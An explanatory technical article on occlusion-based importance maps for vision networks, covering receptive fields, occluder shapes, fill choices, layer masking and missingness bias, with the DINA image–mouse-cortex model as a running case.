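# Occlusion-based importance maps and the image regions extracted from them

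## What an occlusion map measures and where the method comes from

An occlusion map shows which parts of an image a vision network depends on. To make one, a researcher hides a small part of the image, runs the network on the altered copy, and records how much the network's output or internal features change. Repeating this across the image gives a value for every location. The method dates from 2013 and is still in use. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for explaining networks that analyze tissue images, lists among the method's strengths that it needs no gradients and works with any architecture, but classes it as a validation tool rather than a clinically validated method.

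Some researchers also cut the map at a threshold and treat each connected region above it, a "blob", as an object to count, measure and describe. In *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image–Neural Latent Representation Alignment*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this with a network that matches pictures to activity in the mouse visual cortex, and drew conclusions from the blobs about how that cortex represents a scene.

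### Feature maps, units and receptive fields

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of numbers, one per pixel. In the common 8-bit format, the numbers run from 0 for black to 255 for white (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). A convolutional network passes this grid through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of small grids of learned weights, called kernels. The layer places a kernel over one part of its input, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds up the products. It repeats this at every position. For instance, a kernel with negative weights on the left and positive weights on the right gives large values where the image changes from dark to light, going left to right.

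The layer outputs a feature map, which *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) defines as a block of numbers with a height, a width and a depth. The depth is the number of channels, one for each kernel. A unit is the value of one channel at one location. Because the layer applies the same kernels everywhere, shifting the image shifts the feature map with it. The textbook chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks*, in Dive into Deep Learning, treats this property as central to the design. A location in the feature map therefore corresponds to a place in the image.

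The term "receptive field" comes from physiology. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that neurons in the early visual cortex of cats and monkeys respond to edges and bars within one small patch of the visual field. In a convolutional network, a unit's receptive field is the region of the input image that can affect its value. The architecture determines its size. One layer of 3 by 3 kernels gives a field 3 pixels wide, and a second layer widens it to 5. In general, n layers of k by k kernels, moved one pixel at a time, give a field n(k − 1) + 1 pixels wide. Layers that shrink the feature map make the field grow much faster.

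That figure is the theoretical receptive field, which is only an outer limit. A pixel at the centre of the field can influence the unit along many paths through the layers, while a pixel in the corner has only one path. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) proved that for a simple stack of n layers with k by k kernels and equal weights, the influence falls off from the centre roughly as a Gaussian (bell) curve with a standard deviation of √(n(k² − 1)/12) pixels. Twenty layers of 3 by 3 kernels have a theoretical field 41 pixels wide, but the standard deviation is under 4 pixels. In a network they trained to label street scenes, the top units had a theoretical field of 505 pixels and an effective one of about 150.

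### Occlusion as a comparison

Let x be an image and x_p a copy in which something else has replaced the pixels of part p. Let f be any number that one can read off the network, such as the score for a class or the value of a unit. The occlusion difference for that part is

Δ(p) = f(x) − f(x_p)

and the method assigns this difference to p. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide credit for a prediction among its inputs, write it the same way. Suppose a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.90 for "dog". If hiding the dog's face lowers this to 0.30, the face receives 0.60; if hiding a patch of grass lowers it to 0.88, the grass receives 0.02. A negative value means that the hidden part had been counting against the class. When f is a whole feature map instead of one number, subtraction gives a block of differences, and the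 researcher needs a further rule to turn that block into a single feature change.

The usual alternative to occlusion is the gradient, which measures the rate at which f changes for an infinitesimal change in a pixel. One backward pass through the network yields the gradient for every pixel, whereas occlusion needs a separate run for each position of the occluder. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) separates the two families because occlusion treats the network as a black box, while gradient methods work backwards through its layers.

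The gradient and the occlusion difference can disagree completely. For example, a unit's value f might rise with the brightness b of some patch until b reaches 1 and then stay flat, so that f = min(b, 1). At b = 3 the gradient is zero, because a slightly brighter or darker patch makes no difference, but replacing the patch with black lowers f from 1 to 0. Conversely, if a patch is already nearly the same grey as its replacement, the occlusion difference is close to zero however steep the gradient is. The methods can disagree because the gradient measures the slope at the original image, while occlusion compares that image with a altered one and depends on both equally.

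Δ(p) therefore never depends on the image part alone. Sarpong and Commey hold that every attribution method rests on assumptions, and with occlusion these concern the shape of the hidden part and what replaces it. The mask's size also matters because, according to the pathology review, a large mask may remove several features together, while a small one can amplify noise.

The effects of hiding parts of an image separately also don't necessarily add up to the effect of hiding them together. Suppose f is the larger of two values, a and b, which come from different parts of the image and both equal 1. If hiding a part sets its value to 0, hiding either part alone leaves f unchanged, but hiding both lowers it to 0. A low value on an occlusion map therefore means that hiding that part has little effect on f as long as everything else stays visible, though the part may still carry a good deal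 of information.

### The grey square and the random patch

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) made the first occlusion maps in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to test whether a classifier locates the object in a photograph or relies on the surroundings. They trained an eight-layer network on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories, then slid a grey square across test pictures. At each position they recorded the probability of the correct class, the most probable label, and the total activity in one channel of the fifth and last convolutional layer. They chose the channel that responded most strongly to the uncovered picture.

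In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face lowered both the channel's activity and the probability of "pomeranian". With the face hidden and the ball still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". So the network was using the object and not just its context, at least in the three pictures the paper shows.

The other two pictures are more instructive for making maps from internal features. In a photograph of a car, the chosen channel responded most to the lettering on the bodywork, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. In a picture with several objects, the channel responded to faces, while the classifier depended on the dog. Zeiler and Fergus attribute the mismatch to the classifier's use of many channels at once. The same picture and square can therefore give two different maps, depending on whether one records the channel's response or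 the class probability. A high value on a map of feature changes means that the features changed, but the network's final answer may not have.

A less famous experiment in the same paper measured changes in features instead of class scores, which is closer to what later authors do with whole feature maps. Zeiler and Fergus hid the same part of the face in photographs of five dogs, subtracted the features of each occluded image from those of the original, and checked how often the signs of the changes disagreed between dogs. At layer 5 the disagreement score was 0.067 for the right eye and 0.107 for randomly chosen parts, so hiding an eye changed the features in a fairly consistent way across dogs. At layer 7 the two scores were nearly equal (0.069 and 0.073).

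Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, used occlusion to measure receptive fields. They compared two networks with the same architecture, one trained on ImageNet's objects and the other on Places, a collection of 2.4 million images in 205 scene categories. They counted each channel as one unit, regardless of where in the image it responded. For each unit, they picked the images that activated it most from a set of 200,000. They then made copies of each picked image, each with an 11 by 11 patch of random pixels in a different place, moving the patch 3 pixels at a time. They report about 5,000 copies per image, which is consistent with the 72 positions along each side, or 5,184 in all, that an image 224 pixels wide allows.

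Zhou and colleagues recorded the change in the unit's activation at each occluder position and called the result a discrepancy map. A single map reflects both the unit's receptive field and the content of one picture. To separate the two, they centred each map on the location of the unit's strongest response and averaged the centred maps. The sizes below are side lengths in pixels, treating each receptive field as a square.

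| Layer | Theoretical size | Measured, Places network | Measured, ImageNet network | Places size as share of theoretical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 | 94% |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 | 56% |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 | 53% |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 | 46% |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 | 37% |

At pool5, the deepest layer in the comparison, a unit that could in principle respond to a square 195 pixels wide responds measurably to one about 72 pixels wide, roughly a seventh of the area. The gap widens with depth, as would be predicted by the later mathematical analysis of Luo and colleagues, who measured influence with gradients instead of patches. The average size hardly differs between the two networks, which suggests that it depends more on the architecture than on the training task. Individual units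 vary a lot, though, with a spread at pool5 of over 20 pixels for one network and 20 for the other.

These sizes also depend on the size of the patch used to measure them. An 11-pixel patch still overlaps a 19-pixel field when its centre lies 14 pixels from the middle of the field, so the raw map of a pool1 unit can extend over 29 pixels. A measured size of about 18 pixels depends on where one draws the edge.

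### DINA: pictures matched to mouse visual cortex

Wang and colleagues applied occlusion to DINA (Dual-Tower Image–Neural Alignment), a system of two networks that has no classes. The image tower takes a picture, and the neural tower takes the activity that the picture evoked in a mouse's primary visual cortex (V1), the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. Each tower produces a single-channel feature map with 16 rows and 64 columns. Training uses batches of 128 picture–response pairs to make the two maps similar for matching pairs and dissimilar for mismatched pairs.

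The recordings are public. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2018), in *Code to analyze recordings of 10,000 neurons*, describe showing mice 2,800 natural images, each at least twice, on three screens around the animal. They recorded about 10,000 neurons at a time with two-photon calcium imaging, in which a microscope detects light from a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, which reanalyses recordings from one of the mice, reports that the mouse could run freely on a floating ball and that the experimenters chose the images from ImageNet by hand, leaving out any that were more than half uniform background. The images measure 68 by 270 pixels, and each pixel covers one degree of the mouse's visual field.

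Inside the image tower, each block of layers splits its channels into two streams. The local stream applies 3 by 3 kernels, and the global stream uses self-attention, in which every location takes in information from every other, with weights that depend on their contents. The streams then exchange information. After seven such blocks, a small final network reduces 128 channels to one. Each cell of the resulting 16 by 64 map corresponds to a piece of the image a little over 4 pixels on a side. But the global stream connects every cell to the whole image, so the theoretical receptive field of every unit is all 18,360 pixels. The kind of arithmetic that gives 195 pixels for pool5 therefore can't identify a smaller region that a unit mainly responds to, and that region has to be measured.

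The neural tower takes neurons' responses as input, not a picture. It scales a learned vector for each neuron by that neuron's response, applies self-attention across the neurons, reduces each neuron's vector to one number, and converts the list of numbers into a 16 by 64 map.

Wang and colleagues trained a separate model for each mouse and tested it on 280 held-out images. Given only a neural response, the model ranks all 280 images by how well their maps match. Averaged over four mice, the correct image ranked first 36.8% of the time, against 0.36% by chance, and in the top five 60.5% of the time. First-place accuracy ranged from 22.1% to 59.3% across mice. A baseline that paired VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, with a simpler neural readout ranked the correct image first 26.7% of the time and in the top five 56.6% of the time. Wang and colleagues report that the baseline's feature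 maps looked like noise, while DINA's had a coherent spatial layout, which makes an analysis of image regions attractive.

Wang and colleagues conclude from further tests that the match depends mostly on coarse, low-level visual structure. First-place accuracy was 4.8% for mice that had viewed whitened images, in which coarse structure no longer dominates, and 32.9% for mice that had viewed images reduced to the eight dimensions most closely tied to neural responses.

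None of this shows where in a given picture the feature map gets its information. The occlusion analysis was meant to find which regions contribute most, and whether the map draws on a few separate places or evenly on the whole picture. The answer was not obvious in advance, because masking one stream at a time had shown that the global stream alone preserves the map much better than the local stream alone.

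The resulting maps differ in kind from those of 2013 and 2014. Wang and colleagues compare the entire 16 by 64 map before and after occlusion and obtain a separate result for every image, whereas Zhou and colleagues averaged over many images to characterise one unit. Wang and colleagues call the result a receptive field map, but "importance map" is clearer because it describes one image and all the units together. The map describes only the image tower. No mouse viewed a picture with a part hidden, so any inference from the map to V1 depends on the match between the two towers.

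Their procedure, from picture to blob statistics, has six steps:

1. Occlude: hide one part of the image with a soft Gaussian window, at each point of a regular grid.
2. Measure: compute how far the feature map of each altered copy lies from the original.
3. Accumulate: spread each feature change over the pixels that the window covered, and average where windows overlap.
4. Normalise: rescale the map so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1.
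5. Threshold: keep the pixels above 0.6 and group connected ones into blobs.
6. Describe: count the blobs, measure their areas, and characterise the edges inside them.

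## The shape of the occluder and the problem of false edges

The simplest occluder is a square with hard sides, like the grey one that Zeiler and Fergus slid across photographs. It hides part of the image, but it also adds edges. For example, a clear sky has no structure to hide, so if a mid-grey square covers part of it and the network's features change, the change comes from the square's own sides and corners.

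Many kernels in a network's first layers respond to edges, so false edges affect these layers most. With 3 by 3 kernels, a 10 by 10 square leaves 64 kernel positions wholly inside it and 80 that cross its border, so the new edge affects more first-layer units than the fill alone does. Later layers may discard an edge that belongs to no object, so false edges probably distort class scores less than they distort comparisons of internal feature maps.

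### What networks do with a hard border

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, show the effect in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. They masked a square in the middle of a dog photograph and plotted a slice of the activations a few layers in. When they filled the masked area with zeros at every layer, a bright line appeared along the top of the mask. Greying out the square in the image itself also left edge artifacts. The researchers suggest that the abrupt change at the mask's border activates edge-sensitive filters, which is the natural explanation, though the plot shows only one image.

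In their larger experiment, they hid more and more of each ImageNet picture and measured the network's accuracy. They divided the pictures into either 16 by 16 squares or irregular segments produced by the Quickshift algorithm, then hid the pieces in random order or started with those most relevant to the correct class. The table gives the average accuracy as the hidden share rises from 0 to 100%. The last row shows the results for their own remedy, layer masking.

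| How they hid the pieces | Squares, random order | Squares, most relevant first | Irregular segments, random order | Irregular segments, most relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.395 | 0.124 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.463 | 0.137 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.551 | 0.159 |

Hiding the most relevant pieces of an image first does more damage than hiding pieces at random, as expected, when the pieces are irregular segments, but it does less when they are black or grey squares. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute this to scattered squares looking like a maze or a crossword, whereas the most relevant squares tend to lie together and form a single blot. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, had already found that ResNet-50's predictions drift toward "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton" as random patches turn black.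 This kind of shift, caused by the unnatural look of images with parts removed, is called missingness bias. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) continues the work on correcting it.

A sliding occluder covers one place at a time, so it can't produce a crossword-like pattern. But the experiment shows that a classifier's output can depend on the outline of the missing region.

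The outline of a mask can also reveal the object it hides. Blacking out a pair of sunglasses exactly leaves a black patch shaped like sunglasses. To measure this effect, Balasubramanian and Feizi masked the relevant objects in ImageNet pictures, then cut each mask into four quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner. The rearranged mask covers the same area in the same colour but no longer has the object's shape. It also uncovers parts of the object, so accuracy should rise. A small rise suggests that the shape of the intact mask was already helping the network identify the object.

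For sunglasses and obelisks, the rise was much smaller with black or grey masks than with layer masking, and for T-shirts it was negative in some cases. The fill colour contributes to this, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey. It can also push the network towards a wrong label. With black masks, the network often labelled the prairie grouse, a bird, as a black grouse. A sliding square or round window keeps the same shape everywhere, so it leaks much less information about the object than an object-shaped occluder does.

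### Layer masking

Balasubramanian and Feizi's remedy is to run the network on the visible part of the image only. Alongside the image they keep a mask, a grid with 1 for visible cells and 0 for hidden ones, and they carry both through the network. A convolutional layer with k by k kernels then works as follows:

1. Set the hidden cells to zero.
2. Give each hidden cell next to the visible area the average of its visible neighbours. Count the new cells as visible and repeat, k times in all. This is neighbour padding.
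3. Apply the layer's kernels to the padded grid.
4. Update the mask: an output cell counts as visible if at least one visible cell, not counting the padding, lay under the kernel.

The next layer starts again from step 1 with the new grid and mask, so it discards any value that came entirely from padding. Near the end of the network, where ResNet-50 averages each channel over the whole map, the method averages over only the visible cells.

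Step 2 matters because some kernels straddle the border of the hole. Discarding their outputs would shrink the visible region at every layer until nothing remained, while keeping them with zeros in the hole produces the bright line described above. Padding continues the image smoothly into the hole as far as the kernels reach.

With layer masking, ResNet-50 stayed above 70% accuracy without retraining, even when up to half of each picture was hidden in 16 by 16 squares. Hiding random squares also lowered accuracy less than hiding the most relevant ones, as one would expect if the crossword pattern was no longer distorting the network's predictions.

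Almost all of layer masking's gain in accuracy over grey fill depends on smoothing the border with neighbour padding. Averaged over the different segments and orders, accuracy was 0.440 for grey fill, 0.450 for layer masking with zeros in place of neighbour padding, and 0.560 with the padding. Partial convolution, a technique from image repair that gives extra weight to kernels on the border, scored 0.192 on randomly hidden squares, barely above black fill.

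How much harm a false edge does depends on what the network has learned to ignore, so layer masking isn't always the best remedy. EfficientNet and a version of ResNet-50 were both trained on images with grey patches, and both did better with plain grey squares than with layer masking (0.661 against 0.561 for EfficientNet, with squares in random order).

Layer masking also loses one advantage of occlusion, which is that it works on any network without internal changes. It relies on layers with small kernels, but the global stream in DINA's image tower connects every location to every other. For a small occluder, layer masking may not differ much from a smooth fill, because step 4 keeps every cell with some visible input and the hole therefore shrinks from layer to layer. In ResNet-50, which starts with 7 by 7 kernels and halves the map twice early on, a 10 by 10 hole closes before the first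 main block of layers.

### DINA's Gaussian window

Wang and colleagues leave the network alone and soften the occluder instead. For a window centred on the pixel (x₀, y₀), they define

G(x, y) = exp(−[(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)²] / 2σ²)

which equals 1 at the centre and falls toward 0 in all directions. The occluded image is a blend of the original image I and the mean brightness m of the area under the window:

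I_occ(x, y) = (1 − αG(x, y)) · I(x, y) + αG(x, y) · m

They set the width σ to 4 pixels and the strength α to 1, and cut the window off at 6σ + 1 = 25 pixels on a side. For example, if the window's mean brightness is 120, a pixel with a brightness of 200 becomes 120 at the centre, 151 at 4 pixels from the centre, 189 at 8 pixels, and 199 at 12 pixels, the window's edge.

Wang and colleagues' stated reason for this shape is to avoid artificial edges, which could distort the measured feature change. Their description of the method gives no comparison with a square, but the size of the benefit is easy to work out. Put brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose the window lies on an even patch that differs from the fill by 0.5. (With the local mean as fill, this requires darker or lighter content elsewhere under the window; where the whole area is even, the fill equals the image and no occluder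 of any shape leaves a trace.) A hard square makes a jump of 0.5 from one pixel to the next. The Gaussian is steepest at a distance of σ from the centre, where its slope is

0.5 · e^(−1/2) / σ = 0.5 · 0.607 / 4 ≈ 0.076 per pixel

or less than a sixth of the jump. A kernel that compares pixels two apart narrows the gap somewhat, because the jump is still 0.5 while the Gaussian's difference roughly doubles to 0.15.

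The window does have a small hard edge. At the middle of each side, 12 pixels (three sigma) from the centre, G is e^(−4.5), or about 0.011, and one pixel further out it is 0. The step is therefore about 1% of the difference between image and fill. For a difference of 0.5, this is a little over one level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The step is smaller toward the corners.

Spatial frequency gives a fuller comparison. Any window shape is a sum of waves, with long waves for its broad form and short ones for its sharp details. The table compares the Gaussian with a 10 by 10 square, which hides about the same amount in total. Each figure is the strength of waves running parallel to one side of the square, as a share of the strength at zero frequency.

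| Wavelength in pixels | 10 by 10 square | Gaussian, σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90% | 82% |
| 20 | 64% | 45% |
| 10 | 0% | 4% |
| 6.7 | 22% | under 0.1% |
| 4 | 14% | under 0.1% |

The square has no strength at a wavelength of 10 pixels because exactly one wave fits across it and cancels out, but its strength returns at the shorter wavelengths to which small edge kernels respond. The square's short waves also lie mainly in the horizontal and vertical directions, so kernels tuned to those orientations respond to it more strongly, while the Gaussian's strength is nearly the same in all directions. At wavelengths of 20 pixels and more, the two shapes are much more alike.

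These figures apply to an even patch. Where the image has fine detail under the window, removing that detail also changes short waves, but the method is supposed to measure that change.

### The cost of softness

A Gaussian window with a strength of 1 fully replaces only the pixel at its centre. At a distance of one sigma, it replaces 61% of a pixel's value. Of the 625 pixels in DINA's window, only 9 lose more than nine-tenths of their original value, and only 69 lose more than half. A stripe or contour 4 pixels (one sigma) from the centre keeps 39% of its contrast. If the network responds to faint contours nearly as strongly as to bold ones, it can still use much of what the occluder was meant to hide.

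Balasubramanian and Feizi object to partial changes such as blur and noise because a network may depend heavily on part of an image and still be robust to a mild disturbance of it, which makes the measured change small and misleading. The objection applies to most of the area under a Gaussian window. A low value on DINA's map could mean that the network doesn't depend on a region, or that a fainter copy of it is enough.

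The sum of G over all pixels is the total amount removed, 2πσ², or about 100 pixels' worth for σ = 4. A fair comparison is therefore with a 10 by 10 square, which removes about the same amount. A 25 by 25 square has the same outer size as DINA's window but removes more than six times as much, so any difference between the two maps would reflect the amount hidden as well as the softness.

The matched pair still differs in two ways. About 38% of the Gaussian's removal falls outside the central 10 by 10 area, so each value in the map depends on a wider neighbourhood, which affects the map's resolution. On a patch of uniform brightness, the Gaussian's sum of squared brightness changes is also only half the square's, so by that measure its nearest match would be a 7 by 7 square.

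### Soft windows in Atari games and medical images

Several researchers had used soft occluders before DINA. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, wanted to know which parts of the screen matter to a network that plays video games. They rejected the grey square because it adds colour and edges; a grey square might, in their example, raise a classifier's confidence that a picture shows an elephant. Their altered frame is

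Φ = I · (1 − M) + A · M

where I is the frame, A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, and M is a Gaussian window with a variance of 25, and so a σ of 5 pixels. The blur that produces A is a separate Gaussian with a σ of 3. So the larger number sets how much of the frame changes, and the smaller one sets how strongly. Apart from the blurred fill, the formula is the same as DINA's with α = 1.

Greydanus and colleagues used frames of 80 by 80 pixels and centred a window on every fifth pixel in each direction, which made 256 altered copies per frame. For each copy, they calculated half the squared distance between the network's raw action scores before and after blurring. They describe the blur as adding uncertainty about position. When the window lies over the ball in Pong, for instance, the ball's pixels spread out and the network has less exact information about the ball's position.

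*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) reused this window with the same variance, but measured the change in the network's last hidden layer instead of its output. The method therefore combines a soft occluder with a comparison of internal features, which makes it similar to DINA's.

MONAI, an open-source library for deep learning on medical images, uses a Gaussian occluder by default. The default box is 16 pixels wide and sigma is a quarter of that, or 4 pixels, the same as in DINA. But MONAI only multiplies the image by one minus the Gaussian, so the centre fades to zero instead of to the local mean. On a uniform patch, where DINA's occluder would change nothing, MONAI's leaves a spot unless the patch is already at zero.

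The box also ends about two sigma from the centre, where a Gaussian is still noticeably above zero. MONAI rescales the window so that it falls to zero at the farthest corner, but at the middle of the sides it still removes between 12% and 20% of each pixel's value. The documentation's statement that the image is unchanged toward the edges of the box is therefore only roughly true. For a uniform patch 0.5 away from zero, the step there is between 0.06 and 0.1, a range that includes the steepest slope of DINA's window, 0.076 per pixel. Enlarging the box while keeping the same sigma in pixels would soften the border, but this requires changing the code because the tool ties sigma to the size of the box.

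Like a Gaussian, an interpolated mask avoids sharp borders. *RISE* (2018) describes a method that hides many places at once with random masks. It makes each mask by enlarging a small grid of zeros and ones to the size of the image with linear interpolation, so the mask's values change gradually between neighbouring cells.

### Artifacts that a soft window leaves in place

A network can respond to an occluder as if it were an object even when the occluder has soft edges. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, applied the soft-edged, blurred window of Greydanus and colleagues to networks that steer simulated robot arms toward a target. Some of the networks at times responded to the blurred spot as if it were the target, so the maps showed importance in places where the only relevant thing was the occluder.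 The maps improved when Dai and colleagues kept the soft window but replaced the blur with the matching part of an average image, made from many frames of the same task.

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, tested maps by starting from a fully altered frame, restoring the pixels that each map ranked highest, and checking how fast the network's original output returned. Maps made with blur did comparatively well when the altered frame consisted of random pixels and poorly when it was black. Blurring was meant to avoid dependence on the choice of fill, but such a map still describes sensitivity to one kind of disturbance.

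Huber and colleagues also noticed that these maps changed little when they scrambled the weights of the network's output layer, which should have changed them a lot. Replacing the blur with black made hardly any difference. Changing the score formula so that it depended only on the chosen action largely fixed the problem, so not every fault in these maps comes from the soft window.

The window also interrupts any contour or texture that runs through it. A long contour that crosses the window's centre fades out and reappears on the other side, which adds two line ends that the original image lacked. In a striped or textured area, the window leaves a smooth patch surrounded by texture. A unit that responds to line ends or changes in texture can react to these artifacts, even if the window's mean brightness exactly matches the surroundings.

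For DINA, the broad shape of the spot is the most serious of these remaining artifacts. Wang and colleagues' own tests indicate that the match between pictures and neural activity depends mostly on coarse structure, and a Gaussian keeps most of its strength at coarse scales. The soft window removes false detail that the feature map may have been fairly insensitive to anyway, but it leaves a smooth light or dark patch, roughly 10 pixels across, wherever the local mean differs from the content it replaces.

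## What replaces the hidden pixels

A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so an occluder must replace the pixels it hides with other values. The feature change measures the effect of that replacement.

Black became a popular fill because a zero input contributes nothing in a simple model. Jain and colleagues point out that this reasoning fails when the occluder covers only part of the image or when the network adds constant terms. They also find no clear justification for the usual alternatives.

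### What each fill removes, leaves and adds

The table assumes that the fill fully replaces the hidden pixels. Under a soft window, some of the original content also remains.

| Fill | Removes | Leaves | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or another constant | All colour and detail | Nothing | A flat patch that stands out wherever the surroundings differ from it |
| Dataset mean | All colour and detail | Nothing | A flat patch, mid-grey for most photographs |
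| Local mean | Contrast within the window | Average brightness or colour | A smooth patch in textured areas |
| Blur | Fine detail | Coarse shapes and colours | A smudge |
| Noise | All colour and detail | Nothing | Speckle |
| Inpainting | What the surroundings don't predict | What they do predict | Invented content |

A constant fill affects light and dark content unequally. Black barely changes dark hair but greatly changes a white shirt, so *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) offers white as an alternative. Sarpong and Commey describe the same problem in gradient methods that use a black reference image, where the result doesn't distinguish pixels that are important to the model from pixels that are merely nonzero. Filling with the dataset mean, which for ImageNet has red, green and blue values of 124, 116 and 104, barely changes mid-grey content.

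Blur preserves more of the original image than the other replacements do. Jain and colleagues blurred whole photographs with a Gaussian with a sigma of 10 pixels and could still roughly make out the contents. Noise erases the original completely, but its speckle adds many small edges. Tokas and colleagues also blur the noise, which removes the speckle without restoring any of the original.

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, compared four fills on 1,000 photographs of birds. They replaced every pixel of the bird and counted how often a classifier still gave the correct label. Accuracy was 92.3% on the originals, 26.4% after blurring, 13.3% with grey, 8.9% with inpainting and 4.4% with noise. They conclude that inpainting removes the bird's features more effectively than blur or grey. But a fill can also lower accuracy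 by disturbing the network. Noise presumably does this, since grey and noise both erase everything inside the bird's outline, yet accuracy with grey is three times as high.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the two effects separately. They measured removal by how much a fill lowered the network's class scores, and unnaturalness by the distance, in the network's features, between the altered image and the nearest ordinary image. None of the fills they tested, including the local mean, did well on both. With most fills, the network still made confident predictions even when the fill covered the whole picture. They propose using a fill image computed so that the features in the network's second-to-last layer are all zero, but this fill suits only the network used to compute it.

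### Local-mean fill and the contrast confound

Subtracting the original image from DINA's blend gives the change at each pixel:

I_occ − I = αG · (m − I)

Each pixel moves toward the local mean by the window's value at that pixel times the pixel's deviation from the mean. This works well for a small object on a plain background. Suppose a lamp 5 pixels wide has a brightness of 255 and the wall behind it has a brightness of 55. The mean over the 25 by 25 window is 63, so the lamp's centre falls from 255 to 63, close to the wall's brightness, while its corners fall to about 105.

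In a flat region, however, the fill matches the pixels it replaces, so the feature change is zero no matter how much the network depends on the region's brightness.

Nearly flat regions have a milder form of the problem. Consider a simplified network that responds only to the pixel at the window's centre, where G is 1. Its features change by 5 units per level of brightness in a patch of sky and by 1 unit per level in a patch of gravel.

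| Patch | Centre pixel | Local mean | Units per level | Score with local mean | Score with grey (128) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 222 | 220 | 5 | 10 | 470 |
| Gravel | 168 | 128 | 1 | 40 | 40 |

The network is five times as sensitive to the sky as to the gravel. With local-mean fill, the sky scores only a quarter as much as the gravel, while with grey fill it scores nearly twelve times as much. Neither result is the true one, since grey fill would give a mid-grey wall a score near zero.

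For small changes, then, the map shows roughly the network's sensitivity multiplied by local contrast. If brightness varies around the mean with a standard deviation of s throughout the window, the total pixel change (the root of the summed squares) is about s√(πσ²), or 7.1s for σ = 4. Even if the network were equally sensitive everywhere, the map would still peak where the image has the most contrast.

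Large, even regions show up only as outlines. For example, if a dark hill has a brightness of 60 and the sky behind it 180, a window centred more than 12 pixels inside the hill changes nothing, while one centred on the boundary has a mean of about 120 and changes the pixels near its centre by almost 60 levels. This matters for DINA because Wang and colleagues found that the match between pictures and neural activity depends mostly on coarse structure, and their occluder leaves the broad layout of light and dark largely intact. The occluder also favours regions that contain edges or texture, so finding edges inside the blobs is weaker evidence than it seems about what the network uses.

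In a linear model, f = Σwᵢxᵢ + b, replacing pixel i with a fill cᵢ changes f by wᵢ(xᵢ − cᵢ). Picard and colleagues use such models to show that the best ranking of pixels depends on the fill. With zeros, the ranking follows each weight times the pixel's value, but with added random noise it follows the weight alone. Adding equally strong noise to every pixel would therefore remove the map's dependence on local contrast, but the map would then measure sensitivity to a disturbance rather than what the image's content contributes.

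A precaution that takes less computation is to keep the local mean as the replacement and make a second map of how much it changes the pixels, which requires no network. Where both maps peak, contrast alone may explain the peaks. DINA's formulas don't include this comparison.

### Missingness bias

The fill can also cause missingness bias. Jain and colleagues, who coined the term, blacked out 16 by 16 pixel squares of ImageNet photographs in random order, most relevant first or least relevant first. ResNet-50's predictions changed quickly with all three orders. With a quarter of the picture hidden, its new labels were largely unrelated in meaning to the original ones. It labeled one photograph of a flatworm as a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were missing.

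Jain and colleagues also tried the dataset's mean colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel, and got much the same results as with black. Blur reduced the bias but left more of the picture visible.

The bias also affects importance scores. LIME hides random sets of image regions and fits a linear model to the outputs, which gives each region a weight. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight fill colours and compared which squares ranked highest. For ResNet-50, the rankings from different colours agreed hardly better than random ones. Retraining the network on pictures with half their squares missing largely solved the problem, but the scores then explain the retrained network rather than the original.

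These experiments hide far more of the image than a sliding occluder does. One DINA window removes the equivalent of about 100 of 18,360 pixels, so the bias in any single copy is probably small. But the real feature changes are also small, so an artifact of similar size is enough to distort the map.

To measure the bias, Jain and colleagues tracked how often the network predicted each class. Sridhar, Xue and Wong, in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (March 2026), turn the comparison into a single number, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

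D = Σ q_c · ln(q_c / p_c)

Here p_c is the share of unaltered images that the network assigns to class c, and q_c is the same share for altered images. D is 0 when masking leaves these shares unchanged. If a network labels half of a set of brain scans "tumour" and half "healthy", and masking raises "healthy" to 90%, then D = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

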